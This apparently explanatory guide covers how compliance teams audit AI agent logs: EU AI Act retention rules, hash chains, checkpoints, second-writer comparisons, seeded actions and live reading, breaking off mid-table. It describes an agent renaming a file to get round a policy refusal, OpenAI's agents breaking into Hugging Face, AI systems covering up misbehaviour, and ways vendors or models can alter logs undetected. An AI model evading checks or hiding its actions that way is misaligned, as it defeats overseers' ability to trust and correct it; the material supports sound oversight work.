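- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.
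- **Article 26** places the same six-month minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the system, again for logs under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- **Article 13** requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, as the text on Mishcon de Reya's site shows. A compliance team should ask the vendor for this part of the instructions.

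Article 12 lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment agent has to decide which events are relevant, and the article doesn't mention tool arguments, grants or policy versions.

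Six months is a short retention period for an audit. If an auditor starts in mid-January 2029 and wants to examine all of 2028, the vendor may have lawfully deleted everything from before mid-July. Sharif recommends twelve months for high-risk systems, but even then the first two weeks of 2028 could be missing. (Sharif's draft wrongly attributes the six-month rule to Article 12.) The duty to keep logs covers only those "under their control", so a customer may have nothing to keep when the vendor hosts the log. Neither Article 19 nor Article 26 entitles the customer to a copy, so the contract has to provide for one.

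*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns against offering an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The approval field in the log can supply some of this evidence.

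An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500 stresses that these dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could therefore correctly tell a customer in 2028 that its agent has no logging duty under the Act.

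The European Union also allowed the Commission to limit some duties for AI in regulated products, including those in Articles 12, 13 and 19, where product law already offers equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects. It cannot limit the duties in Article 26 this way.

### Standards that are still missing

A vendor that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and then published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest were still in development, including the planned logging standard, prEN 18229-1, so no vendor can yet claim the presumption for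 its log.

AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, has published a guide to record-keeping for use in the meantime, but it isn't legally binding. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools share, labelled its naming conventions for agent traces "in development" that year, so field names could change. The IETF draft on agent authorization by Kasselman and colleagues is also unfinished. A contract that relies on the ISO standard or OpenTelemetry's conventions should specify the edition and be checked against the current one.

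There is more agreement on making agents auditable than on the format of their logs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, in a report from a meeting in Singapore with input from leading AI developers. Until the standards arrive, the most useful list of log fields is the one a customer derives from its own rules.

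### Full records and privacy

If the log recorded every field in full, the law firm would have a second copy of its clients' secrets, and every auditor who read the log would see them. Data protection law still applies to such logs and can override the six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26. Nian and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the exposure, each with some drawback for the auditor, but they have not established which of these preserve enough detail for an audit.

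**Redaction** removes sensitive fields or parts of them. If the firm removes recipients entirely, the auditor can't check any rule that depends on them. Keeping only the address's domain is enough to check a ban on outside email, but not to check that the agent wrote to a particular lawyer. The harness could instead compare the address with the approved list and record only the result, but the auditor would then have to rely on the harness's comparison being correct.

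**Hashing** replaces content with a fingerprint. If the firm still has the client file, an auditor can hash it and confirm that the agent emailed exactly that file. But if the agent changed even one comma before sending it, the hashes won't match or show how similar the files were. Sharif's format prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log and combines all of a tool's arguments into a single hash. To confirm that an email went to the newspaper, the auditor would have to reproduce every argument exactly, including the subject line. Recording the recipient in a separate field avoids this.

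Hashes also protect short or predictable content poorly, because anyone can hash a list of likely values and look for a match. For example, in Sharif's sample log of a £500 payment, the hash of the details sent to a sanctions check begins with the same sixteen characters as the hash of empty input. This is presumably a placeholder, but in a real log it would suggest that the agent had sent the sanctions service no details to check.

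**A separate store** holds the full content under stricter access controls, with an identifier that links it to the log. This is probably the best arrangement for the law firm, since an auditor could work from the log and request the content of only a few emails. It fails if the two stores have different deletion dates. If the content is deleted after 30 days and the log after a year, the auditor has eleven months of hashes and no content to compare them with.

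**Retention limits and deletion** reduce how much can leak, but they also remove evidence permanently. Sharif proposes that when a person exercises the legal right to erasure, the vendor should replace the log entry with a "tombstone" that keeps its time, its place in the sequence and the type of action. The auditor can then see that a tool call took place, but not what it did. The format sets the tombstone's outcome to "success", even if the original action failed or a policy blocked it, so an auditor who counts outcomes should leave tombstones out. Each tombstone should match an erasure request, because a vendor could otherwise use tombstones to remove embarrassing entries.

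### Testing the fields on a sample

The test needs a raw export of the log, because a console may hide fields or fill them in from other sources. A compliance team can do most of the test in a spreadsheet.

1. Write down each rule in the claim and the fields it depends on.
2. Take 30 entries at random. Add a few that involve a refusal, an error, a retry, an approval and a handover to another agent, because logs often omit details when something unusual happens.
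3. Mark every field in each entry as usable, empty or meaningless. "Latest" is not a model version, and "system" is not a person.
4. Pick one entry for each type of action and describe what happened using only the log. Then look at the email, file or payment itself and compare.
5. Follow the correlation identifier from the entry to the approval and to the outside system's record, and then back again.
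6. For a few hashed fields, request the original content and recompute the hash.
7. Find the oldest entry and the oldest stored content, and compare their dates with the promised retention period.
8. For each rule, record whether the available fields could settle it. If not, name the missing field.

A field that the software never records will be missing from the first entry the team reads. Occasional gaps are harder to find. If a field is usable in all 30 random entries, the team can be 95% confident that it is unusable in fewer than 10% of the log, but that could still be many entries. A program can search the whole log for empty fields, but a person has to judge whether the recorded values are meaningful.

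When the test shows that a field is missing, the vendor can usually start recording it from the next release. Older entries will still lack it, so the customer should note the date of the change and expect undecidable verdicts for earlier actions.

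## Testing whether the log is complete and unaltered

Even if every log entry names its recipient, someone may have changed an entry (a failure of integrity) or left one out (a failure of completeness). Signing a log or making it "tamper-proof" protects only its integrity, though vendors often offer such logs as a solution to both problems.

### Hash chains

A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it. For entry number n, the software computes

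hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the content of the entry, hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, ‖ means joining the two, and H is a hash function, usually SHA-256. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, such as the 64 zeros used in *halo-record*, an open-source package that records agents' actions.

Suppose the law firm's agent logged three actions on the Friday of the newspaper email. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

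| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the case folder | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Emailed client records to the newspaper | 3fa1 | b70c |
| 3 | Emailed a summary to the outside lawyer | b70c | 58de |

If a vendor employee changes "the newspaper" in entry 2 to "the outside lawyer", an auditor who recomputes that entry's hash gets a different value, say 91e4 instead of b70c. If the employee also replaces b70c with 91e4 in entry 2, entry 3 no longer matches, because it still lists b70c as the previous hash. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also breaks the links.

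However, the employee can also recompute entry 3. Anyone can calculate SHA-256, so a vendor that holds the whole log can change an entry, recalculate every later hash and produce a chain that passes every check. Removing the last entry is even easier, since no later entry refers to it. Only someone who had kept the original final hash, 58de, would notice.

*halo-record* is advertised as an audit trail that the vendor runs but cannot edit. A commenter on *Halo*, brian_kuan's Hacker News post announcing the package, asked why a vendor that holds the chain couldn't edit it and then reseal it. The vendor could, and the edit would go undetected unless someone else had a copy of the final hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system for agents, is clearer that only an outside copy of the hash would expose a rewrite of the whole table. The system's chain also numbers the rows,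 so its checking tool can tell a missing row from a changed one.

An auditor should also ask which fields the hash covers. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes a format for exporting an agent's log in which the hash covers seven fields, including the time and the tool's name. The hash leaves out the tool's inputs and outputs so that software can shorten or redact them without breaking the chain. A vendor using this format could change the recipient of the newspaper email, and the verification program would still report that the log was intact. *aiAuthZ* handles this better by including a hash of the content in the chain, so the operator can later delete the content and the chain remains valid.

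A compliance team can test whether the vendor's verification program detects alterations by changing a recipient in a copy of the exported log and running the program on it, which takes a few minutes.

### Signatures

The vendor's software signs a log by using a private key to compute a signature from the final hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This exposes changes by people who don't have the private key, such as an intruder who gets into the log's storage, but not changes by the vendor, which can rewrite the chain and sign it again.

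Stone's draft makes the signature optional. The exported file contains the log, the public key and the verification program, so an auditor who relies on the file alone checks the vendor's log with the vendor's own key and program. Stone recommends a separate key registry when the authenticity of keys matters. The auditor should at least get the public key from another source and run an independent copy of the program.

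Some logs that vendors describe as signed use HMAC, in which the same secret key creates and checks the signature. The file log in Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance*, a tutorial for an open-source toolkit, works this way. An auditor needs the key to check the signatures, but anyone who has the key can also forge them, so HMAC can't settle a dispute between a vendor and its customer.

### Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

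Checking a hash chain normally requires the whole log, which may contain other customers' data. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For entries A, B, C and D, the software hashes each entry, combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another, then combines these two into a hash called the root.

To prove that C is in the log, the vendor supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines it with the hash of D, combines that with the hash for A and B, and checks the result against the root. For a log of a million entries, this takes about 20 hashes. But if the auditor receives the root only on the day of the audit, the proof shows that C is in the log that day, but not what the log contained a month earlier.

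The auditor therefore needs someone outside the vendor to store a checkpoint, which is a copy of the root or final hash, usually with the number of entries. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* requires an untrusted log to prove that individual events are still in it and that its current version is consistent with earlier ones.

Suppose the law firm receives a checkpoint at 6 p.m. every day, and Friday's covers 1,204 entries. If the vendor deletes the newspaper email on Monday, the first 1,204 entries no longer produce Friday's hash. The firm then knows the vendor changed the log, though not necessarily which entry. But if the vendor deleted the email at 5 p.m. on Friday, the checkpoint wouldn't reveal it. Crosby and Wallach say the protection covers only events from before the logger turned dishonest, and nobody knows when that was. Hourly checkpoints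 would leave the vendor much less time to delete an entry before a checkpoint covers it.

A dishonest vendor could also keep two versions of the log and send different checkpoints to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026) guards against this by having several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it and adding a timestamp from an outside service. Customers who should have received the same checkpoint can also compare their copies.

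Witness services for agent logs are at an early stage. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, intends to fund it with a hosted witness that would store only the number of records and the latest hash. A commenter on Kuan's post objected that no well-known organisation hosts such a witness, and Kuan agreed that someone outside the vendor has to fill the gap. Meanwhile, the law firm can store the daily checkpoints itself, though it may want a neutral witness if it expects to need to convince a court or an insurer.

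Some projects store the hashes on a blockchain instead. This can serve the same purpose, but it doesn't make the log complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which uses a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal.

### The integrity scale

Nian and colleagues grade log protection on four levels. The last column shows what a vendor with full control of its own systems could still do undetected.

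| Level | Protection | What the vendor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | No way to verify the entries | Change, delete or reorder anything |
| 1, append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them | Change the content of an entry |
| 2, hash-chained | Hashes link each entry to the previous one | Change an entry and recompute the chain |
| 3, signed | Outsiders can check digital signatures without relying on the original system | Change an entry, recompute the chain and sign it again |

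At every level, the vendor could also leave an event out of the log. The scale has no level for outside checkpoints, so a vendor can reach the top level while holding the only copy of its log.

Dai and colleagues use a stricter ladder. A log that only the harness writes can't get above rung 1, even with a hash chain. For rung 2, a system outside the harness must also keep its own record of the same actions, and the two records must be compared. Rung 3 adds an outside checkpoint, and rung 4 requires a record that several parties keep. Of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined, fourteen were at rung 0 and two at rung 1. A vendor could truthfully advertise "level 3" for a log that belongs on rung 1, so the customer should ask who holds the signing key and who has earlier copies of the final hash.

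### Why a perfect log can still be incomplete

Zhao compares two possible histories to prove that a vendor's own records can never support a claim about every action. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid approval. In the other, it also sends email c without approval and leaves it out of the log.

The log contains a and b in both histories, so anyone who has only the log must reach the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

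A more skilled reader can't tell from the log whether the agent sent c, because the log contains no trace of it. Signatures and checkpoints don't help either. The vendor signs a and b, the witness stores a count of two, and every check passes in both cases.

*halo-record* correctly states that an operator can hide an event by deleting its record or by never writing one. A witness can expose a deletion made after a checkpoint, but it has nothing to compare if the record never existed. *halo-record* therefore overstates what its witness can do when it says the witness can give a verdict on completeness.

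The log from the law firm's mail gateway would differ between the two histories, provided c had to pass through the gateway. If the agent can also send messages through a web-based mail service, the gateway's log may be the same in both histories too. So an auditor has to check that the agent can't bypass the second writer.

Zhao's proof is about certainty, but an auditor may reasonably accept less. A vendor with careful engineers and no reason to hide anything probably has a fairly complete log. The proof also generously assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them.

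### What readers can detect from the log alone

Dai and colleagues tested how much a reader can learn from records that only a harness writes. They first searched the source code of the sixteen frameworks, most of them for programming agents, for a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check without trusting the software. None had one, though three had a partial version. An AI model scored the frameworks, and a model from another company repeated the scoring with the same overall result. The sample leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

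They then ran five of the harnesses (aider, cline, mini-SWE-agent, opencode and SWE-agent) on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, for 140 runs. Eight of the tasks reproduced faults from real systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Models from three companies read each record, explained the fault and whether the agent had fixed it, and quoted passages as evidence. The models also judged whether records had been altered, using 115 pairs of altered and unaltered copies.

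| Result | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault correctly | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| Evidence the model called corroborated | 87% | 96% | 94% |
| Evidence corroborated under the study's rules | 69% | 41% | 48% |
| Altered records flagged | 49% | 85% | 49% |
| Unaltered records flagged | 5% | 42% | 20% |

The records clearly helped, since the same models named the fault in only 3% to 17% of runs when they saw just the final code. The exact figures depend on the grader. The table shows the majority verdict of three graders, and the strictest put Claude at 72%. Claude had also driven the agents in these runs, but it still named the fault in 83% and 88% of runs driven by other companies' models.

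The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. A quotation counted as corroborated if it came from a source such as a tool's output rather than the agent's own account. Quoting an agent's statement that "all checks pass", for example, doesn't establish that they did. The models overstated the corroborated share of their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude would do this again on runs by another company's model, and found that it overstated the share by 30 points. The study's rules were lenient, because they accepted tool outputs as corroboration even though the harness usually records those too. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness hadn't written.

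None of the models reliably detected alterations. Gemini caught the most, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Human volunteers caught 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. If 10 records in 1,000 were altered, Claude would flag about 5 of them, along with about 50 unaltered ones.

Omissions were especially hard to spot. In a smaller test, Dai and colleagues asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether records were faithful, and neither could reliably tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. Claude rejected 7 of 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

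Claude did reject all 14 records that contained a false sentence about passing tests. When asked only what had happened in the run, it had quoted that sentence as the agent's report every time. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore ask it directly whether anything looks false. The harness's hash chain was valid for all 28 falsified records because they were already false when the harness wrote them.

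### What a second writer can detect

To get a second record, Dai and colleagues used software outside the harness to log everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program started and every file changed. They called this log the ledger. A program then compared it with the harness's own record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an addition or a change.

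They tried this on records that the comparison rules had not been written for, reading one record at a time as an auditor would.

| Test | Additions found | Changes found | Omissions found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out records, five harnesses | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 | 109 of 115 |
| New runs with the rules fixed beforehand, three harnesses | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 | 64 of 66 |

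The test with new runs is stronger evidence, mainly because it gives a fairer measure of false alarms. A harness legitimately writes some text that never reaches the model, so the rules need exceptions. On the held-out records, the check for additions and changes wrongly flagged 1 of 115 unaltered records, but the authors had added some of the exceptions after reading those records. With only the exceptions named beforehand, it flagged 37. For the new runs, they settled every rule and exception in advance, and the check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

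When the authors compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from different tasks, the check flagged all 199, which shows that the rules could detect mismatches. In later tests of two more harnesses under the same rules, the checks raised no false alarms on 56 unaltered records and found 52 of 56 alterations. After seeing the results for one of these harnesses, the authors had to correct how their scoring program read its records.

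The check for omissions correctly reported missing tool calls in 15 of the 84 unaltered records. SWE-agent had failed to save 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) across its 28 runs. This may be the most useful result for a compliance team, which is probably more likely to encounter software that loses events than a vendor that hides them.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false text that would escape the check. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but 35 others succeeded by using one gap in the rules. After a one-line repair, all 50 attempts in the next round failed. But the repaired check wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records, while the original had flagged none.

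The ledger has several limits:

- The harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model. If the harness changes that output in its record, the ledger has only the program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, to compare it with.
- The check doesn't cover the prompts that the harness itself writes.
- The ledger shows that the agent said something, not that it was true. When a harness misreported a failed test to both the model and the record, the model traffic contained the same falsehood. The exit codes exposed it in all 11 cases.
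- Whoever operates the ledger could rewrite it. In the 84 new runs, the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.
- The study covered programming tasks of at most seven minutes, with one operator.

The law firm's vendor hosts the agent, so it would presumably run any such ledger too. The firm therefore also needs log entries written by something the vendor doesn't control.

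### Matching the log against outside records

Each type of action needs its own second writer. These are the most likely candidates:

| Action | Second writer | What its record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Mail gateway | Who used a shared account; messages sent through other services |
| Payment | Bank or payment processor | Whether a person approved the payment; payments from other accounts |
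| Sign-in or grant of access | Identity provider, the system that signs in users and programs | What the agent did with its access |
| Model call | Model provider | Whether the harness carried out the tool call that the model requested |

The model provider's records may be the hardest to get, because the vendor usually holds the account and copies may not last long (Dai and colleagues retrieved theirs within 24 hours). Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed for the decision rule, with limits on access and retention.

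The compliance team can then proceed as follows:

1. **Look for ways around the second writer.** Ask the IT department whether the agent can reach other mail services or payment accounts.
2. **Get the second record directly from whoever keeps it.** Include an extra day at each end of the period, because an action near midnight may have different dates in the two records.
3. **Write down the matching rule and the permitted exceptions before comparing anything.** For emails, the rule might require the same message identifier, or the same recipient and attachment hash within two minutes.
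4. **Match in both directions.** Look for each delivery in the agent log, and then for each log entry in the gateway's record. Use each entry only once, or one log entry could account for two emails.
5. **Explain every mismatch with evidence.** "Probably a retry" is not an explanation unless a record shows the retry.
6. **Repeat the comparison with the gateway's record for a different month.** Almost nothing should match. If much does, the rule is too loose.

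The second writer can lose entries too. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording multi-agent systems, has outside recorders number the entries on each channel they monitor, so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. The numbering doesn't reveal entries missing from channels that no recorder monitors.

Suppose the law firm compares its records for June. The gateway delivered 412 external emails from the agent's account, and the agent log contains 409. The totals differ by 3, but matching the emails one by one yields only 405 pairs, leaving 7 deliveries without a log entry and 4 log entries without a delivery.

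| Mismatch | Number | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | 3 | An employee sent them from the shared account, as the gateway's client identifier shows |
| Delivery only | 2 | The gateway delivered the same message twice |
| Delivery only | 1 | The agent logged it just before midnight on 31 May |
| Delivery only | 1 | None found |
| Log only | 2 | The gateway rejected the messages |
| Log only | 1 | The recipient was inside the firm, so the message didn't pass the gateway |
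| Log only | 1 | None found |

As with the extra email in the March example, the firm can't blame the agent for the unexplained delivery until another record shows who sent it. The unexplained log entry may be an email the agent reported sending but never sent, which could matter a great deal if it contained a court filing. The audit report should list both as unresolved. It should also mention the two rejected messages if the log recorded them as successful.

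### Seeding the log with known actions

Some actions, such as reading a file on the vendor's servers, leave no second record that a customer can obtain. The firm can still test the log by having the agent perform known actions and checking whether they appear in it.

If the log randomly omits a share p of all actions, the probability that n seeded actions all appear is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if all 59 appear, the firm can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of actions are missing. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 seeded actions, the same number as for a random sample of emails. The 5% limit is not very reassuring for an agent that sends 2,000 emails a month, because up to 100 could be missing.

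One seeded action missing from the log contradicts a claim that every action is logged, as long as the firm can show that the action took place. For emails, staff could have the agent send harmless documents to addresses that the firm controls and keep the messages that arrive as proof. They should use ordinary accounts, spread the requests randomly over the period and avoid words like "test". The mix of actions should resemble the agent's real work.

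The calculation assumes that a seeded action is as likely to be missing as any other. This is reasonable if entries disappear because a server occasionally crashes, but not if the vendor omits particular entries on purpose. A vendor that deletes only the newspaper email will pass with 59 out of 59, and adding more seeds wouldn't reveal the deletion.

A log can leave out particular kinds of events even when nobody is being dishonest. Of the 37 tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records, 21 came from replies in which the model had requested several calls at once. Seeded tasks that led to only one call at a time would not have exposed this fault. The firm should therefore include complicated requests, errors and retries among its seeded tasks.

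Outside checkpoints make it harder for the vendor to leave entries out of the log deliberately. With hourly checkpoints, the vendor can't wait until a reporter calls to delete an embarrassing entry. It has to decide within the hour, usually before anyone knows which email will cause trouble. The vendor could still program the harness never to log emails to newspapers, and only a second system that keeps its own record, such as the firm's mail gateway, would reveal that.

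## Reading agent runs live and after the fact

After matching the agent log against the mail gateway, the law firm knows which emails its agent sent. But it doesn't know why the agent chose the newspaper's address, whether an employee had pasted that address into the request, or whether the agent had tried another one first. To find out, somebody needs access to the run and time to read it, and there are usually far more runs than anyone has time to read.

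### Four ways to reach the runs

A customer or auditor with a read-only role can view the log in the vendor's console. An export is a file of log entries. A compliance interface lets the customer's software request log entries automatically, and a live stream sends a copy of each entry to the customer's system while the agent works. In a supervised session, a reviewer reads the log entries on the vendor's machines with a vendor employee present.

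Details vary between vendors, but this is the usual division of control:

| Form of access | Who can filter it | Who can delay it | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | The vendor, which chooses the events and fields on display | The vendor | The vendor or the customer's account administrator; older entries vanish from view too |
| Export or compliance interface | The vendor, which chooses the products and events it covers | The vendor, which decides when records become available | The vendor, for new downloads only |
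| Live stream | The vendor before sending; the customer's IT department after arrival | The vendor, though arrival times expose a long delay | The vendor, for new entries only |
| Supervised session | The vendor, which chooses the systems to open | The vendor, which sets the date | The vendor, at any moment; the reviewer may leave with only notes |

The vendor has some control over every form of access, so a customer should prefer one where interference leaves evidence. Live streams are best for exposing interference. If the customer's system records when each entry arrives, a log entry stamped 16:42 that arrives at 19:00 needs an explanation. The customer can also check later exports against its stored copies. If an entry received on Friday is missing from Monday's export, either someone has removed it or the export leaves out entries of that kind. A quiet stream may mean that the agent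 is idle or that the connection has failed. An hourly count of entries, sent even when it is zero, would distinguish the two.

The vendor can record what a reader searches for in the console, so an auditor who types in the newspaper's name shows the vendor what they are investigating. Downloading the logs for the whole period and searching them elsewhere avoids this. The compliance team should also confirm that the role is read-only by trying, in a test account, to edit an entry, approve an action and change a setting.

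The agent should not have access to the viewing tools. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. METR wants companies to treat the software for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure.

Reviewers can see the most in a supervised session, including harness code and traces that the vendor would never send to a customer, but they have little time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, then six in total after return visits.

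Reviewers can make better use of a short session by choosing the runs from an export beforehand. They should give the vendor the run numbers only when the session starts, so that nobody can prepare those runs in advance.

The law firm could sensibly use a live stream every day, compare it with a monthly export, and hold a supervised session for the few runs it cannot explain from either.

### What a compliance log can leave out

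Even a company's excellent compliance log may not cover the agent a customer uses. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each sell agents through several products, and a customer shouldn't assume that one log covers them all. The same applies to smaller vendors that offer a web application, a desktop program and an API.

Before relying on a compliance log, the team should look up these points in the vendor's current documentation:

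- **Products.** Which applications does the log cover, and on which subscription plans?
- **Place of work.** If the agent works in an employee's browser or on a laptop, do its actions there reach the log?
- **Tool calls.** Does the log contain the agent's actions with their arguments, or only what the user typed and what the agent replied?
- **Unattended runs.** Does it include tasks that start on a schedule, when no user is signed in?
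- **Dates.** When did logging begin for each product, how soon do entries become available and when does the vendor delete them?

Vendors change their coverage as they release new versions, so the team should save a dated copy of the documentation with its audit papers. It should also test each product. An employee can ask every agent the firm uses to save a harmless file under a unique name, then search the compliance log for those names the next day. If a name is missing, the team can ask about that product before an incident occurs.

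### Live reading and reading finished runs

Someone reading a run live may be able to prevent or limit harm. A reader who saw the email to the newspaper go out at 16:42 on Friday could have phoned that afternoon and asked the newspaper to delete the file.

Live readers can also collect evidence that isn't in any log. Records can't show what an approver understood, but a reader can call Alvarez ten minutes after an approval and ask which address was on the screen, which Alvarez will have forgotten by the annual audit. A live reader can also copy content that the vendor deletes after 30 days. Reading more often doesn't replace keeping records, though. In an economic model by Gans and Holden (NBER working paper 35878), more frequent checks help only if the evidence survives.

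Someone who reads a finished run can compare the whole sequence with the outcome. Suppose a policy check refuses an email at step 9, the agent renames the attachment at step 12, and the email goes through at step 14. At step 12, a live reader sees the agent rename a file, which is harmless in most runs. Only the complete run shows that the agent got around a refusal. A second person can also read the finished run and reach an independent verdict, while nobody can repeat a live reading under the same conditions.

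Someone who reads a run live and can stop the agent is one of the firm's controls, so somebody else has to audit that control along with the others. Suppose a member of the compliance team saw the newspaper's address on Friday, mistook it for a client's press office and let the email go. If the same person audits the run in August, they have a reason to excuse their own mistake. Accountants call this a self-review threat.

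The firm should therefore assign live reading and auditing to different people. It should also log what the live reader did, including alerts that the reader opened and dismissed, because a decision to do nothing otherwise leaves no record. The firm should count separately the runs that a reader rescued. If a reader stops 10 of 500 runs just before they go wrong, those 10 shouldn't count as the agent's successes.

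### How well methods predict and locate failures

CatchBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, tests live reading on 376 runs from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks, and 660 runs from tau-bench, in which agents use tools to serve simulated customers. Each method reads the first 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of a run and scores the risk of failure.

The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Zhao and colleagues treated 0.70 as the minimum for a useful warning. To test how well methods locate a failure, they used 126 failed runs from a collection called Who&When, in which people had marked the decisive mistake, and counted how often a method's first choice was the marked step.

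| Task | Measure | Random baseline | Range across methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning, SWE-Gym | ROC-AUC | 0.483 | 0.534–0.818 |
| Early warning, tau-bench | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.541–0.645 |
| Detecting failure in a finished run, SWE-Gym | ROC-AUC | 0.483 | 0.319–0.850 |
| Detecting failure in a finished run, tau-bench | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.490–0.665 |
| Locating the failing step, Who&When | Share correct at first choice | 0.119 | 0.048–0.452 |

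The early-warning scores are averages over the four portions of the run. On tau-bench, no method reached 0.70 with any portion, and even with the whole run the best score rose only to 0.665. This matters to the law firm because its agent handles requests with tools and probably resembles the tau-bench agents more than the programming ones. The methods may be weak or the traces may contain too little information, and a reader can't tell which from a low score alone.

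The SWE-Gym scores are much higher, mostly because failed runs in that collection are shorter. A model that used only the size of the trace in the first quarter of each run scored 0.794. Adding information about how the steps depend on one another made no measurable difference, changing the score by 0.005 (95% interval −0.010 to +0.020).

Someone reading a run live couldn't use length this way. CatchBench defines the first quarter by the final length of the run, so a first quarter of five steps always belongs to a run of about 20 steps. Someone watching an agent take its first five steps doesn't know whether the run will end at step 6 or step 60. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a good score at 25% is not an alarm at any particular time. The SWE-Gym results therefore probably make live reading look better than it is.

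The agent could have summarised the case folder perfectly and still broken a rule by emailing it to the newspaper in the same run. A method that predicts task failure isn't designed to catch that, but many rules can be checked without prediction. For example, a program that receives the live stream can compare each recipient with the list of approved addresses as soon as the entry arrives. Live reading is most useful for simple checks like this, while questions about why an agent did something can usually wait until the run is finished.

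Language models were clearly the best at locating mistakes in finished runs. GPT-5.5 picked the marked step in 45% of the failed runs, compared with 12% for random choice and 21% for the best method without a language model. Its lead over the next three models was too small to be sure of. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45% and 50% over repeated trials. The models received at most 1,500 characters of each step, so they may have missed evidence in long tool outputs. Their task was easier than an auditor's in one respect, because every run had failed.

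So a model's first choice is a reasonable place to start reading, but it is wrong at least half the time. The auditor should read backwards from that step to find where the bad information entered the run, and forwards to see what the agent did with it. When confidential records can't go to a language model, a shortlist from a simpler method can help. One such method ranked steps by features of their execution, and its top three included the marked step about 10 percentage points more often than the top three from a ranking by position.

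### More actions than anyone can read

In its reconstruction of the July intrusion, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agent between 9 and 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Someone reading one action a minute would need 12 days without a break, or 37 eight-hour working days, to read them all. The agent averaged nearly three actions a minute, so a person reading live at one a minute would have fallen further behind every hour.

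Hugging Face grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would still take 13 working days to read at one cluster a minute. The 17,600 are only the actions that Hugging Face could recover from the agent's logs on a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), so they may not include everything the agent did.

A law firm's document agent is much less busy, but it can easily produce more work in a month than a compliance team can read. The team has to read a sample of runs, and should choose one that lets it draw conclusions about the rest.

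### A sampling plan for one month

Suppose the agent completes 2,400 runs in July. The team sorts them into three groups, placing each run in the first group that fits:

| Group | Runs | Runs to read | Runs that each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|
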